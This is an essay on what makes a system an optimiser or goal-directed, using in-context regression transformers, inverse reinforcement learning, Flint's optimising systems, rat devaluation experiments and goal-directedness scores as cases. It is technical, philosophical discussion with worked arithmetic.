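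Shah's reply was that an outcome can be the entire history of the world, including the agent's own actions. The utility function can then give the agent a point at every moment when it does what it was going to do anyway. A robot that does nothing but twitch maximises such a function, and nobody could catch it in an inconsistency. Since every possible behaviour maximises some utility function of this kind, the fact that an AI maximises one does not show that it has goals. (Where actions can affect how long the agent keeps running, the score has to stay at zero after the first deviation. Otherwise the agent might break the pattern once in order to collect more points later.)

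The construction fails if the utility function can depend only on the state of the world, not on what the agent does. For example, a robot might pace between rooms A and B forever, although it could stay in either. Pacing is strictly the best policy only if a robot in A gains more by being in B next and a robot in B gains more by being in A next. Both cannot be true if utility depends only on the room, so no such function makes pacing the single best policy. A constant utility function makes every policy optimal, including pacing.

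Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, replied to Shah in 2021 that the worry about AI requires only that goal-directed behaviour be likely, not that it follow logically. The same reply applies to neural networks. The trivial objective U exists for every network, but that doesn't affect how likely training is to produce a network with a less trivial one.

Inverse reinforcement learning faces the same problem in practice. It tries to infer an agent's reward function, the score the agent collects for its actions, from the agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, noted that a large set of reward functions makes any given behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. They preferred a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This is a rule of thumb, and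 the observations do not support it over other rules.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described two of the degenerate solutions. One is a constant reward, under which all actions are equally good. The other is U again, which gives a positive reward to the action the agent takes in each situation and zero to the rest. They then worked out how much freedom remains for agents that choose at random but favour better actions. With n situations and k possible actions in each, a reward function has n × k numbers. The agent's behaviour fixes only n × (k − 1) of them, because the probabilities of the actions in each situation must add up to one, so n numbers remain free. For 10 situations and 4 actions, the reward has 40 numbers, and even a perfect record of behaviour fixes only 30.

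Cao and colleagues also found that if two agents have the same reward function but act in sufficiently different environments, or discount the future at different rates, their combined behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant. An agent can favour an action for its immediate reward or for the situations it leads to, and changing the environment separates the two. The method assumes that the reward is the same in both environments, and an observer who doubts that there is a reward at all would have to test this assumption first.

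*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still has to guard against trivial solutions, such as a reward that is equal for every action in every situation. Its method selects the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline known or assumed to be much worse, such as an agent that acts at random.

The closest match to nostalgebraist's distinction comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, where a planner is a function that takes in a reward and returns a way of behaving. For any observed behaviour, they listed three combinations that produce it:

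- a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else
- an "indifferent" planner, which returns the observed behaviour whatever reward it receives, together with a reward of zero
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, together with the first reward multiplied by −1

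The greedy planner, whose actions would change with a different reward, is like the program that differentiates any function it receives, and the indifferent planner is like the fixed formula. The agent behaves the same with either planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann argued that observing it in more environments, or preferring simple explanations, will not necessarily show which one it has. For the regression layers, we can inspect the matrices and see that they contain no input for a loss. Someone who had only the layers' predictions on squared-error problems could not have ruled out a general optimiser set to L2.

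### What a fixed loss rules out

If U is too permissive, we can require the objective to be a loss that the update descends by moving along its gradient, and ask how much is left. Step 2 of the argument includes the phrase "happens to be the derivative of some F", and how much of a coincidence this is depends on the number of parameters.

With only one parameter, every continuous update rule is gradient descent on some loss, because every continuous function of one variable is the derivative of another function. For example, a rule that doubles w at each step subtracts −w from it, which is gradient descent on the loss −w²/2 with a learning rate of 1. This loss keeps falling as w moves away from zero, so a weight that runs off to infinity counts as minimising it. This also weakens one possible defence of the networks, that they represent their objective implicitly because anyone can recover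 the loss from the gradient formula, since anyone can do the same with any continuous formula in one variable.

With two parameters, g has two components, one for each direction. If they are the slopes of a single smooth loss F, then

the rate at which the first component changes with the second parameter = the rate at which the second component changes with the first parameter

Both sides are the same second derivative of F, taken in a different order. With more parameters the equation must hold for every pair, which amounts to saying that the matrix of partial derivatives of g is symmetric. For a smooth g defined on all of space, the converse also holds: if the matrix is symmetric everywhere, some F has g as its gradient. (The condition about all of space matters. If there is a hole in the region where g is defined, g can pass the test and still not be a gradient.)

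The function g(x, y) = (−y, x) fails the test because its first component changes with y at a rate of −1, while its second changes with x at a rate of 1. Drawn on a plane, the arrows of g run anticlockwise around the origin. If g were the gradient of some function F, then F would increase all the way around an anticlockwise circle centred on the origin and be higher on returning to the starting point. This is impossible because F has only one value at each point, so no fixed loss has g as its gradient.

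Most smooth update rules with several parameters fail this test, because the paired rates generally have no reason to match. Saying that an update follows the gradient of one fixed loss therefore rules out most such rules, though it doesn't show that the update can adapt to a different loss. The squared-error step passes because the entry for parameters i and j in its matrix of partial derivatives is the average of xᵢ × xⱼ over the examples, which is the same in either order.

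The test applies only to a rule that specifies an update at every point, not to a finite record of updates. For any finite list of distinct points and the steps taken from them, there is a smooth loss whose gradients match those steps, so an observer who sees only a few thousand steps cannot rule out that they are gradient steps on some loss.

It is also too strict to serve as a definition of optimising. Take the preconditioned step with a rate of 0.20 in one direction and 0.63 in the other, and suppose that the squared error has the matrix of second derivatives

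| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 4 | 1 |
| w₂ | 1 | 1 |

Preconditioning multiplies the first row by 0.20 and the second by 0.63. The off-diagonal entries, which were both 1, become 0.20 and 0.63, so the matrix is no longer symmetric and the step is not the gradient of any fixed loss. But the step still lowers the squared error if the steps are small enough, and it becomes an ordinary gradient step if we measure w₁ and w₂ in suitably different units. The choice of units for its parameters would be a strange reason to deny that a procedure optimises.

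So step 5 is too strong. Some descriptions are stronger than "maximises some function" but weaker than "can adapt to a new objective", and the regression networks fit at least one of them. The critic can reasonably reply that we already call this "implementing gradient descent on L2 loss", and that also calling the network an optimiser adds nothing unless the word means something more.

### When the loss may change at every step

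The claim that an update is gradient descent is again empty if the loss can change from step to step. Suppose that a process changes a list of weights W by any amount D. We can define a loss for that step alone by multiplying each weight by the corresponding entry of −D and adding up the products. The gradient of this linear loss is −D everywhere, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 changes W by exactly D. We can define a new loss in the same way for each later step. Even the update that circles the origin is gradient descent in this sense.

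*Learning without training* (Dherin et al., 2025) uses a loss of this form. Its main theorem concerns a transformer block in which an attention layer feeds a multilayer perceptron. It shows that we can remove a set of examples from the input without changing the block's output if we also change the perceptron's first weight matrix in a particular way.

Suppose the attention layer outputs (1, 0) for a query on its own and (1, 2) when examples come before it, and the perceptron's first matrix is the single row (3, 1). The matrix gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 with the examples and 3 without them. If we change the row to (5, 1), it gives 5 without the examples. The examples therefore have the same effect on this query as adding (2, 0) to the weights, although the actual weights have not changed.

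Dherin and colleagues add the examples one at a time, which produces a sequence of such changes. They prove that each change is a step of stochastic gradient descent, the variant of gradient descent that uses only part of the data at each step. The loss at each step is the linear loss built from the change itself. In the example above, that loss is −2 times the first weight. It keeps falling as the first weight grows, so it has no minimum and gives no reason to stop at 5. We get 5 only because we used 5 to construct the loss. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that any additive update can be written this way.

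The theorem about weight changes is exact without the device. In a ten-layer network, the outputs computed in the two ways agreed to about one part in a million, as the algebra requires. But describing the changes as gradient descent depends on the device, so the description is no evidence that the block optimises anything. The description also applies too widely. Dherin and colleagues point out that the theorem still holds if another kind of layer replaces attention, such as a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time. When they tried this on regression, the changes in the attention-based network shrank towards zero as examples accumulated and those in the recurrent network stayed unstable, yet both sequences are gradient descent on a series of linear losses.

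The change in weights also depends on the query, so two queries after the same examples generally give different weights and different series of losses. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, by contrast, the examples determine one value of w that serves for every query.

Two other results from Dherin and colleagues do bear on optimisation. They show how to build a linear attention layer whose weight change is the ordinary least-squares gradient step, which connects their theorem to the 2022 result, with the same fixed loss. They also fine-tuned the perceptron's weights in a trained transformer by stochastic gradient descent on the regression examples, and compared this with the weight changes that the theorem attributes to the same examples. The two lowered test error in similar ways, and the weight changes pointed in closely similar directions. The algebra did not guarantee this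 agreement, so it is some evidence that the implicit changes resemble learning on a real loss, at least for regression.

### When the model has to work out the objective

Nostalgebraist accepted that the 2022 result on regression networks is relevant to whether a language model takes gradient steps internally, if we assume that the model works towards one fixed objective. That objective might be the usual training loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the token that comes next. The model would then need only a fixed gradient step, since its loss would never change.

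The result cannot explain in-context learning that requires working out the objective from the input. Suppose a prompt lists four waiting times of 2, 3, 4 and 31 minutes and asks for a single guess at the next one. If the prompt states that the penalty grows with the square of the miss, the best guess is the mean, 10. If the penalty is the size of the miss, any guess between 3 and 4 is best, and 10 is worse. Because the numbers are the same in both prompts, a model that answers both correctly must get the loss from the wording. A layer with the squared-error step built into its weights cannot use that information.

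## How changeable an objective must be

If an optimiser must be able to adapt to a new objective, we need to decide how much adaptation is enough. Chan pressed nostalgebraist on this with two hypothetical circuits. One performs gradient descent on any of three losses, L1, L2 and L-infinity, and a prompt selects the loss. (L-infinity scores a line by its largest error.) The other doesn't respond to such prompts, but someone can switch its loss by changing a parameter. Would either be an optimiser? And how much of a circuit could a person alter before the result was a new circuit rather than the old one with a different objective?

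Chan suspected there might be no clear cutoff, as with "agent" and most other terms in AI alignment, and that part of the answer would have to wait for future work. Simple arithmetic supports the suspicion that there is no clear cutoff.

### One loss, three losses, a family of losses

With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) and a starting weight of 0, the misses are −2 and −3. The L2 gradient is −4 and the L1 gradient is −1.5. The L-infinity gradient is −2, because only the larger miss counts.

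The prompted circuit could consist of three fixed formulas and a switch that selects one. Nostalgebraist's complaint would then apply to each formula. The switch would have no setting for a user who wanted to penalise the fourth power of the miss.

A designer could build the circuit with the parameter quite differently. Suppose the loss is the average of |miss|^p / p, where p is a number stored in the circuit. Its gradient is the average over the pairs of

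sign(miss) × |miss|^(p − 1) × x

The result is −1.5 for p = 1, −4 for p = 2 and −31 for p = 4. As p grows, the largest error increasingly dominates, and the best line approaches the one that is best under L-infinity. Testing with Chan's three losses would hardly distinguish this circuit from the one with three formulas, but requesting p = 4 would.

No value of p in this family penalises an overestimate more than an underestimate of the same size. The program that estimates slopes numerically can handle a loss that does, but it fails if the loss is the number of misses larger than 1. That number is 2 at both w = 0 and w = 0.001, so the program computes a slope of zero and w never changes.

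There is no obvious place to draw a line in this series. The layers studied by von Oswald and colleagues have one loss, which puts them at the bottom, and a critic can point that out without knowing where the line belongs.

### Flint's optimising systems

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, had already treated changeability as a matter of degree and separated it from optimising itself. Flint defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way.

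Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If someone pauses it and overwrites the current estimate with 3, the next steps start bringing the estimate back towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer after such a change. Some starting estimates don't lead to 1.414, although Flint allows any number. A negative start leads to minus the square root of two, and with Flint's step size of 0.001 so does a start at 16, because the first step overshoots zero. But the basin, meaning the set of starts that do lead to 1.414, is still far larger than the target.

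Two of Flint's measures matter here. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change could turn it into an optimising system with a different target. Flint's examples show that a system can be robust without being retargetable, and that being easy to divert does not make something an optimising system:

- A ball in a steep valley rolls back to the bottom after a push, but no microscopic change will make it settle somewhere else.
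- A robot that moves a vase to a set place can cope if someone shifts the vase, and a change to a few memory cells would give it a new destination.
- A tree regrows after someone cuts off a branch. To change the shape of its leaves, someone would have to alter the DNA in all of its cells at once.
- A satellite is easy to divert, but after a nudge it simply stays in its new orbit, so it is not an optimising system at all.

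On this account the ball optimises, although its target is hard to change. Flint considers it a weak case because a barrier on the slope would stop it. Adding a robot that lifted the ball over barriers would make the system more robust. It would also make the target easier to change, since flipping one sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead.

This is an alternative to nostalgebraist's criterion. It also avoids the triviality argument, but does so by requiring the target set to be smaller than the basin. That requirement excludes the bottle cap, because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, and a molecule placed outside does not return.

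The regression networks only partly pass Flint's test. After one layer of the worked example, the tokens are (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, −3), which match w = 1. If someone changes all three to match w = 2, giving (1, 0), (2, −1) and (3, −6), the next layer moves the prediction from 6 to 5.25, back towards the least-squares answer of 4.8. But if someone changes only the query token, to (3, −10), later layers still compute their corrections from the example tokens, which match w = 1, so the prediction ends up 7 too high however many layers follow. A program that stores w in one place doesn't have this weakness.

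### The same two properties on a grid

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) formally defines Flint's measures in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its own state and its neighbours'. A "pattern" is any arrangement of live cells, and a "context" is the board around it.

A pattern is robust for a property within a set of contexts if the board reaches that property from every context in the set. A pattern is retargetable for a list of properties if, for each property on the list, some slightly altered version of the pattern is robust for it within one common set of contexts.

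An "eater" is robust in this sense because it absorbs the small travelling patterns called gliders that come towards it, leaving only itself on the board. A glider is like the satellite, since a disturbance can redirect it and it doesn't return to its original path. A glider gun, which emits gliders, is retargetable because someone can rotate it to fire into any of the four quarters of the board.

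Whether a rotation is a slight alteration depends on how we measure it. The essay suggests counting the altered cells, measuring the area they cover, or taking the length of the shortest description of the change, but does not choose among them. Rotating a glider gun changes many cells but takes only a few words to describe. Chan's question about how much of a circuit one may alter also leaves the measure unspecified, and the choice could matter just as much for a neural network. A change to every weight might follow from one short rule, and so have a shorter description than a change to a few weights that follows no such rule.

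The list of properties matters even more. A Turing machine, a simple general model of a computer, can be laid out in live cells so that it computes some function f. It counts as retargetable because a new input x gives it a new target, a board with f(x) on the output tape. By this standard, the attention layer and even a program that doubles numbers are retargetable too. In the layer's case, new examples give it a new best-fitting line to approach. The layer fails only if the list consists of different losses for the same examples, which is the list nostalgebraist had in mind. Calling a system retargetable therefore tells us very little unless we also say which goals it can be given.

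The definitions also suggest that robustness and retargetability may conflict. If a small change can give a pattern a new target, a context that produces this change will divert the pattern from its old target. The Turing machine, for example, is not robust to contexts that alter its input. Similarly, if a network took its loss from the prompt, other content in the prompt could redirect it.

### Solvers built for one purpose

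The obvious objection to making changeability the criterion is that many programs seem to optimise with only one objective. A chess engine that always plays to win has no setting for any other aim, but it examines huge numbers of moves and picks the ones that score best. It would be odd to say that it isn't an optimiser just because it lacks that setting.

The usual reply is that the chess engine's search is separate from its scoring rule. The engine tries a move and the opponent's possible answers, scores the resulting positions, and uses those scores to rate the move. A user can't change the engine's objective, but a programmer can with a small edit. If the programmer replaced the scoring rule with a count of the pawns left on the board, the same search would look for ways to keep pawns.

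This works for the engine, but a LessWrong discussion about redirecting trained AI systems raised a qualification. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, combines its search with shortcuts that apply only to winning. Its tables of solved endgames, for example, would be useless for collecting pawns. The edited engine would still search for moves that serve the new goal, but it would be much worse at finding them. Other shortcuts still work when the goal changes. A program that looks for a path through a maze can estimate the remaining distance to any exit by ignoring the walls. An optimiser therefore keeps more of its skill under a new objective when its shortcuts don't depend on the old one.

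The reply fails for the least-squares formula, which calculates the best w by dividing one sum by another. The formula doesn't propose or score candidates, so it has no search to separate from a scoring rule. To minimise the absolute error instead, a programmer would have to replace the whole formula.

Changeability doesn't require search either. *Selection vs Control*, an essay responding to the 2019 paper on mesa-optimisers, divides optimisation into two clusters. Selection tries out options, gets feedback on each and keeps the best. Control has only one path and steers along it, as a heat-seeking missile does. The definition in the 2019 paper covers only selection. A chess engine is a controller with selection inside it, because every move it plays counts but it chooses each one by search. A missile may track its target with a model of the world and still steer by explicit formulas rather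 than search. A thermostat only compares a reading with a set temperature, yet anyone can change its target by turning the dial.

In a discussion of this distinction, one commenter complained that Flint's definition leaves out optimisers that do not work in steps, such as a program that takes in a convex function (one shaped like a bowl), differentiates it and solves algebraically for the point where the slope is zero. Another participant asked why the computer's initial state couldn't serve as the starting point, since running the program still moves the machine from one configuration to another. The first replied that the target has to be a subset of the configurations where the system can start, and that the computer's initial state may not overlap with the target. Flint's discussion of gradient descent on a computer suggests an answer, because he counts every configuration of a working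 computer that runs the program as part of the basin. But a program that doubles numbers would then also have a basin and a target, so the definition would no longer distinguish solvers from other programs.

The commenter's program differs from the least-squares formula, although neither takes steps. It accepts a function as input.

| Program | Works in steps | Accepts a different loss |
|---|---|---|
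| Estimates the slope numerically and moves downhill | yes | yes |
| Repeats the fixed step 2.5w − 4 | yes | no |
| Differentiates a convex function and solves for zero slope | no | yes |
| Divides the sum of xy by the sum of x² | no | no |

Most people would call the first program an optimiser. The last one returns the minimum, but so would a printed table of answers, so it seems fair to say that it doesn't itself optimise. The 2019 definition and nostalgebraist's criterion differ on the middle two. The second program fits the 2019 definition better because that definition emphasises search, while the third fits the criterion better. The regression networks are of the second type, so anyone who thinks the third program better deserves the word has a reason to side with the critic.

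### A new goal and a changed world

A thermostat can adapt to a new target temperature but not to a change in what its heater does. If someone turns the dial, the thermostat switches the heater on and off to reach the new temperature. But if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use the second kind of change as their test. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The thermostat fails this test, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by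 reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, because the training process would find a new policy for a new environment but the finished policy no longer changes.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that has to go left or right on ice. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right finds the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, the two figures swap. When the mouse learns of this change before settling on a policy, which the paper calls a pre-policy intervention, it goes left. When the change comes after the mouse has settled on a policy, which the paper calls a post-policy intervention, it still goes right and finds the cheese 30% of the time.

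For the regression networks, this supports the critic. If a programmer replaced the squared error in the training code with the absolute error, training would produce different weights, so the system that adapts to the new loss is the network together with its training, not the trained network alone.

But the definition does not distinguish a system that uses a new objective at once from one that has to learn new behaviour by trial and error, and a critic might want to keep the two apart. Kenton and colleagues allow the mouse to become aware of the change by living through many trials, so a creature that adapts only after long retraining can meet the definition. A critical review posted under Flint's essay does not make the distinction either. It goes further and treats learning as essential to agency, since on its account an agent can steer a whole class of universes without knowing beforehand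 which one it is in.

### The devaluation test

Psychologists have had a test for this distinction since the 1980s. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food, and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then gave half the rats an aversion to the earned food and the other half an aversion to the free food. The usual method is to pair the food with an injection that makes the rat sick, as Bouton (2021) describes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. Finally, the rats could press the lever but got no food for it. Those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others.

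The control group rules out the explanation that any food aversion makes rats less active. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The final test is informative because pressing the lever produced no food. If it had produced the spoiled food, even a rat that didn't know what the lever delivered would soon have learned to stop pressing, because each press would have led to something unpleasant. As it was, the rats had never received the food for pressing after they had come to dislike it. To press less than the controls, they had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had separately learned about the food.

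Adams found in 1982 that devaluing the food reduced rats' lever pressing after a little training but not after a lot. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a long series of studies has replicated this. An overtrained rat keeps pressing for a pellet it would refuse to eat. Psychologists call this pressing a habit, and call pressing that depends on the food's current value goal-directed.

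In an experiment in *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to the food pellets pressed just as much as rats without it when pressing produced no food. When pressing produced pellets again, the same rats with the aversion pressed clearly less than the others. A researcher who had run only the rewarded test would have seen behaviour that adapted to the pellets' new value, and could have mistaken a habit for a goal-directed action.

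Whether an action becomes a habit depends on more than the amount of training. Bouton describes rats that were still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewarded presses, although other procedures produce habits after about 360. In those experiments, habits formed when a tone reliably signalled that pressing would earn a reward, but not when pressing was rewarded only half the time. Habits are harder to produce in people, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to create them experimentally.

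Habits can also revert. Bouton's group trained rats until devaluation no longer affected their pressing, then gave some of them an unexpected meal of an unrelated food just before the test. Those rats pressed less for the devalued food. Moving rats to a different box had a similar effect. Failing the test once therefore shows only that an animal wasn't using the outcome's value at the time, not that it can't.

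An overtrained rat's lever press and a fixed gradient step were both produced by a process that was sensitive to an objective, but neither responds when the objective changes. The rat may still be able to press the lever in a goal-directed way. We can check the matrices of a one-layer attention network, and they contain no goal-directed alternative to the fixed step.

### Prompting, editing and retraining

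Researchers can try to change a network's objective by rewriting the prompt, editing the weights or training the network further, and some of these attempts give better evidence than others.

A prompt doesn't change the weights, so a model that responds correctly to a newly stated loss resembles the goal-directed rat. But prompts often include worked examples, which can have the same effect as food in the final test. Suppose a prompt states a loss for the four waiting times of 2, 3, 4 and 31 minutes, and adds several solved problems in which the answer is always the middle value. A model can copy that pattern without using the loss. The equivalent of the unrewarded test is to state the loss, give no solved problems and look at the model's first answer.

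The loss should also be unfamiliar. A model may have learned separately to give the mean when it sees "squared" and the middle value when it sees "size of the miss", in which case it only chooses between two fixed formulas. Suppose the prompt says that each minute of overestimate is penalised three times as heavily as a minute of underestimate. The best guess is then anywhere from 2 to 3. A model that gets this right without having met such a penalty in training must be using the description of the loss, though it need not be using gradient descent.

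Editing the weights, by contrast, tests whether the network represents its objective separately from the rest of its calculation. If changing one number makes a network competently minimise a different loss, as changing p does in the circuit above, the rest of the network evidently works for more than one loss. Researchers have tried to redirect trained planners in this way. If an edit has to replace most of the calculation, its success reflects the editor's work more than the structure of the original network.

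Retraining is the weakest evidence of the three, because further training can give a network abilities it did not have before. The speed of retraining can still be informative. Chan compared retargetable search with a definition from research on goal misgeneralisation, the problem of a capable system that pursues a goal its designers did not intend. By that definition, a model is capable of a task if tuning, by prompting or with a small amount of data, makes it do the task well quickly compared with learning the task from scratch. If a network needed as many training steps to switch from L2 to L1 as a new network needs to learn L1, it would not have had a changeable objective before retraining.

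## The case that "optimiser" describes behaviour, not machinery

The least-squares formula and a long run of gradient steps arrive at the same w, although only the gradient steps search for it. Someone who just wants to predict the answer can ignore this difference, because "it picks the line with the smallest squared error" describes both correctly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied similar reasoning to goals, arguing that we may say a system has a goal to the extent that saying so helps us predict it. In his terms, we take the physical stance towards a system when we predict its behaviour from its construction and the laws of physics, and the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should do given its beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do that.

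### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the two stances into rival hypotheses about the same behaviour. A device description is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an agent description is a function that the system optimises, from which the observer has to work out the outputs.

A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, the part of DeepMind's Go program that proposes moves, plays well even without the program's search. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. Orseau and colleagues therefore think there is a strong case for taking the intentional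 stance towards it, even though it only reacts to the board. Under the 2019 definition, which requires search, playing well is not enough to make the network an optimiser.

The comparison uses Bayes' rule. The observer starts with even odds, and

P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, gave to the observed outputs, and D is the same for the device descriptions.

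Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Devices chose each move based on the last move and the type of cell in front. Agents took the shortest route to one of the balloons but made mistakes at some rate. In the table, surprise is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so a lower number means a better fit.

| Behaviour of the triangle | Device surprise | Agent surprise | Approximate odds |
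|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | over 100 million to 1 for device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 12 to 1 for device |

The detour to the blue balloon still counts as goal-directed, because a system without a goal would be unlikely to get there. On another path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. When each agent could have only one goal, the surprise was 92.1 under the agent hypotheses and 64.5 under the device hypotheses, so a device explained the path better. The researchers then expanded the list of hypotheses to include agents that change goals on the way. For the same path, the agent surprise fell to 30.3, making an agent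 the better explanation.

We can put the regression networks to the same test. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), a minimiser of squared error would predict 4.8 at x = 3, but a one-layer network predicts 3. So "it minimises squared error" describes that network's behaviour poorly, while the one-step formula is short and exact. With more layers, the prediction approaches 4.8 and the two descriptions become about equally good, as they are for the thermostat. On this view, the closer a network comes to the minimum, the stronger its claim to be an optimiser, whether or not it contains gradient steps.

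### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between agent and device with a score. It measures how much better we can predict a system by assuming a particular utility function than by guessing at random. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, and it takes three steps:

1. For each average utility that a chooser could attain, find the most random way of choosing that attains it. This gives a range of predictions, from hopeless to perfect pursuit of the goal, with no further assumptions about the chooser.
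2. Select the prediction that best fits the system's actual choices.
3. Average ln q − ln(1/k) over those choices, where q is the probability that the prediction gave to the option chosen and k is the number of options. If there are several decisions, add up their scores.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction under "it wants cheese" gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability of this prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gets ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

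The cheese hypothesis captures everything predictable about the mouse when there are only two doors, but it may not when there are three. Suppose the mouse picks the cheese door 80% of the time, the leftmost of the other two 20% of the time, and the last door never. "It wants cheese" doesn't distinguish the two empty doors, so it gives each a probability of 0.1. The score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.1 + ln 3, or about 0.46. Someone who knew the mouse's habits exactly would get 0.60. The difference of 0.14 comes from the mouse's preference between the empty doors, which wanting cheese does not explain.

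A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score reflects how unlikely such a result would be by accident, but they suggest that anyone who objects could make the score negative in such cases.

A policy also scores lower when its goal is easy to reach, because more policies do well at an easy task and doing well is therefore weaker evidence of a goal. In a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff along the top, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 as the researchers widened the goal from one square to four. But when a program searched for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The policies always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal narrower than the real one predicted their behaviour better.

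### The trivial objective again

Both methods have to deal with the objective that gives 1 to whatever a program does and 0 to everything else. This objective fits the program's behaviour perfectly, and any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues exclude it by measuring goals only over variables other than the system's own actions, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little.

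Orseau and colleagues can exclude the trivial objective, which merely restates a program, by preferring short descriptions. In the idealised version of their method, a description of ℓ bits gets a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves it. The trivial objective has to contain the whole program. If the program takes 1,000 bits and turning it into an objective takes another 20, the objective starts with about a millionth of the program's weight. Both predict the same outputs, so no observation will change that ratio. "It wants to win at Go" is different because it replaces a long list of weights instead of repeating it. This seems a good answer to the claim that everything is an optimiser. Everything does maximise some function, but that function is usually only a longer description of the behaviour.

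The answer depends on the language we write the descriptions in. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a programming language could abbreviate any description to a single character. Switching languages changes every description's length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. Evidence normally corrects a badly chosen prior because wrong hypotheses make wrong predictions. But a program and an objective that restates it make the same predictions, so evidence can't help us choose between them.

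Even a sensible language gives limited help. A planner and a reward that together produce the behaviour amount to a program for it, so their description can't be much shorter than the shortest such program. Armstrong and Mindermann's trivial pairs come close to this limit. The two researchers argue that a realistic account of a person will be longer, because it includes what the person wants and how they go wrong in pursuing it, which is more than the behaviour alone requires. If so, a preference for brevity would rank the trivial pairs above the true one. It also barely distinguishes a mouse that wants cheese and plans well from a mouse that hates cheese and plans to get what it hates.

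The agent descriptions won on the grid because they included a route planner that didn't count towards their length, while the devices could only react to the cell in front. A device description that combined a route planner with the location of the magenta balloon would have done about as well. Orseau and colleagues recognise that if devices can be any program, the agent side can never win by more than the length penalty for including such a planner. They consider penalising devices for computing time as well as length, but then everything might look like an agent, because agents' planning would still go unpenalised. They suggest doubling the length penalty on goals to compensate, but a system's behaviour can't show that two is the right factor.

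The preference for brevity therefore rules out the trivial objective, provided that a plain mechanical description is among the alternatives, but we can't use it to determine in general whether a system has a real objective.

Filan, in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, raises a different problem with defining an optimiser as whatever we predict best by assuming an objective. Someone who has a program's source code and can run it doesn't need an objective to predict it, so by this definition the program stops being an optimiser once we have the code. A commenter accepted this consequence and argued that nothing is an optimiser except in the mind of an observer. Bubbles in boiling water seem to be born, grow, split and die, yet nobody who knows the physics takes them for agents. Filan answered that he could understand every detail of a program that runs UCB, a standard method for choosing among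 options with unknown payoffs, and it would still seem to him to be an optimisation algorithm. I find no reason in the regression networks to disagree with him, because we know their matrices exactly and the squared error still falls from layer to layer.

### Changing what actions lead to

Orseau and colleagues' method considers only what a system actually does. Kenton and colleagues object that it might therefore count a rock as an agent if the rock happened to be the right size to block a pipe perfectly. They add that behaviour as brief as a single left-or-right choice can't be described more concisely by giving its goal. Their own test, which the mouse on ice illustrated, is whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock fails because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably pass,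 since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

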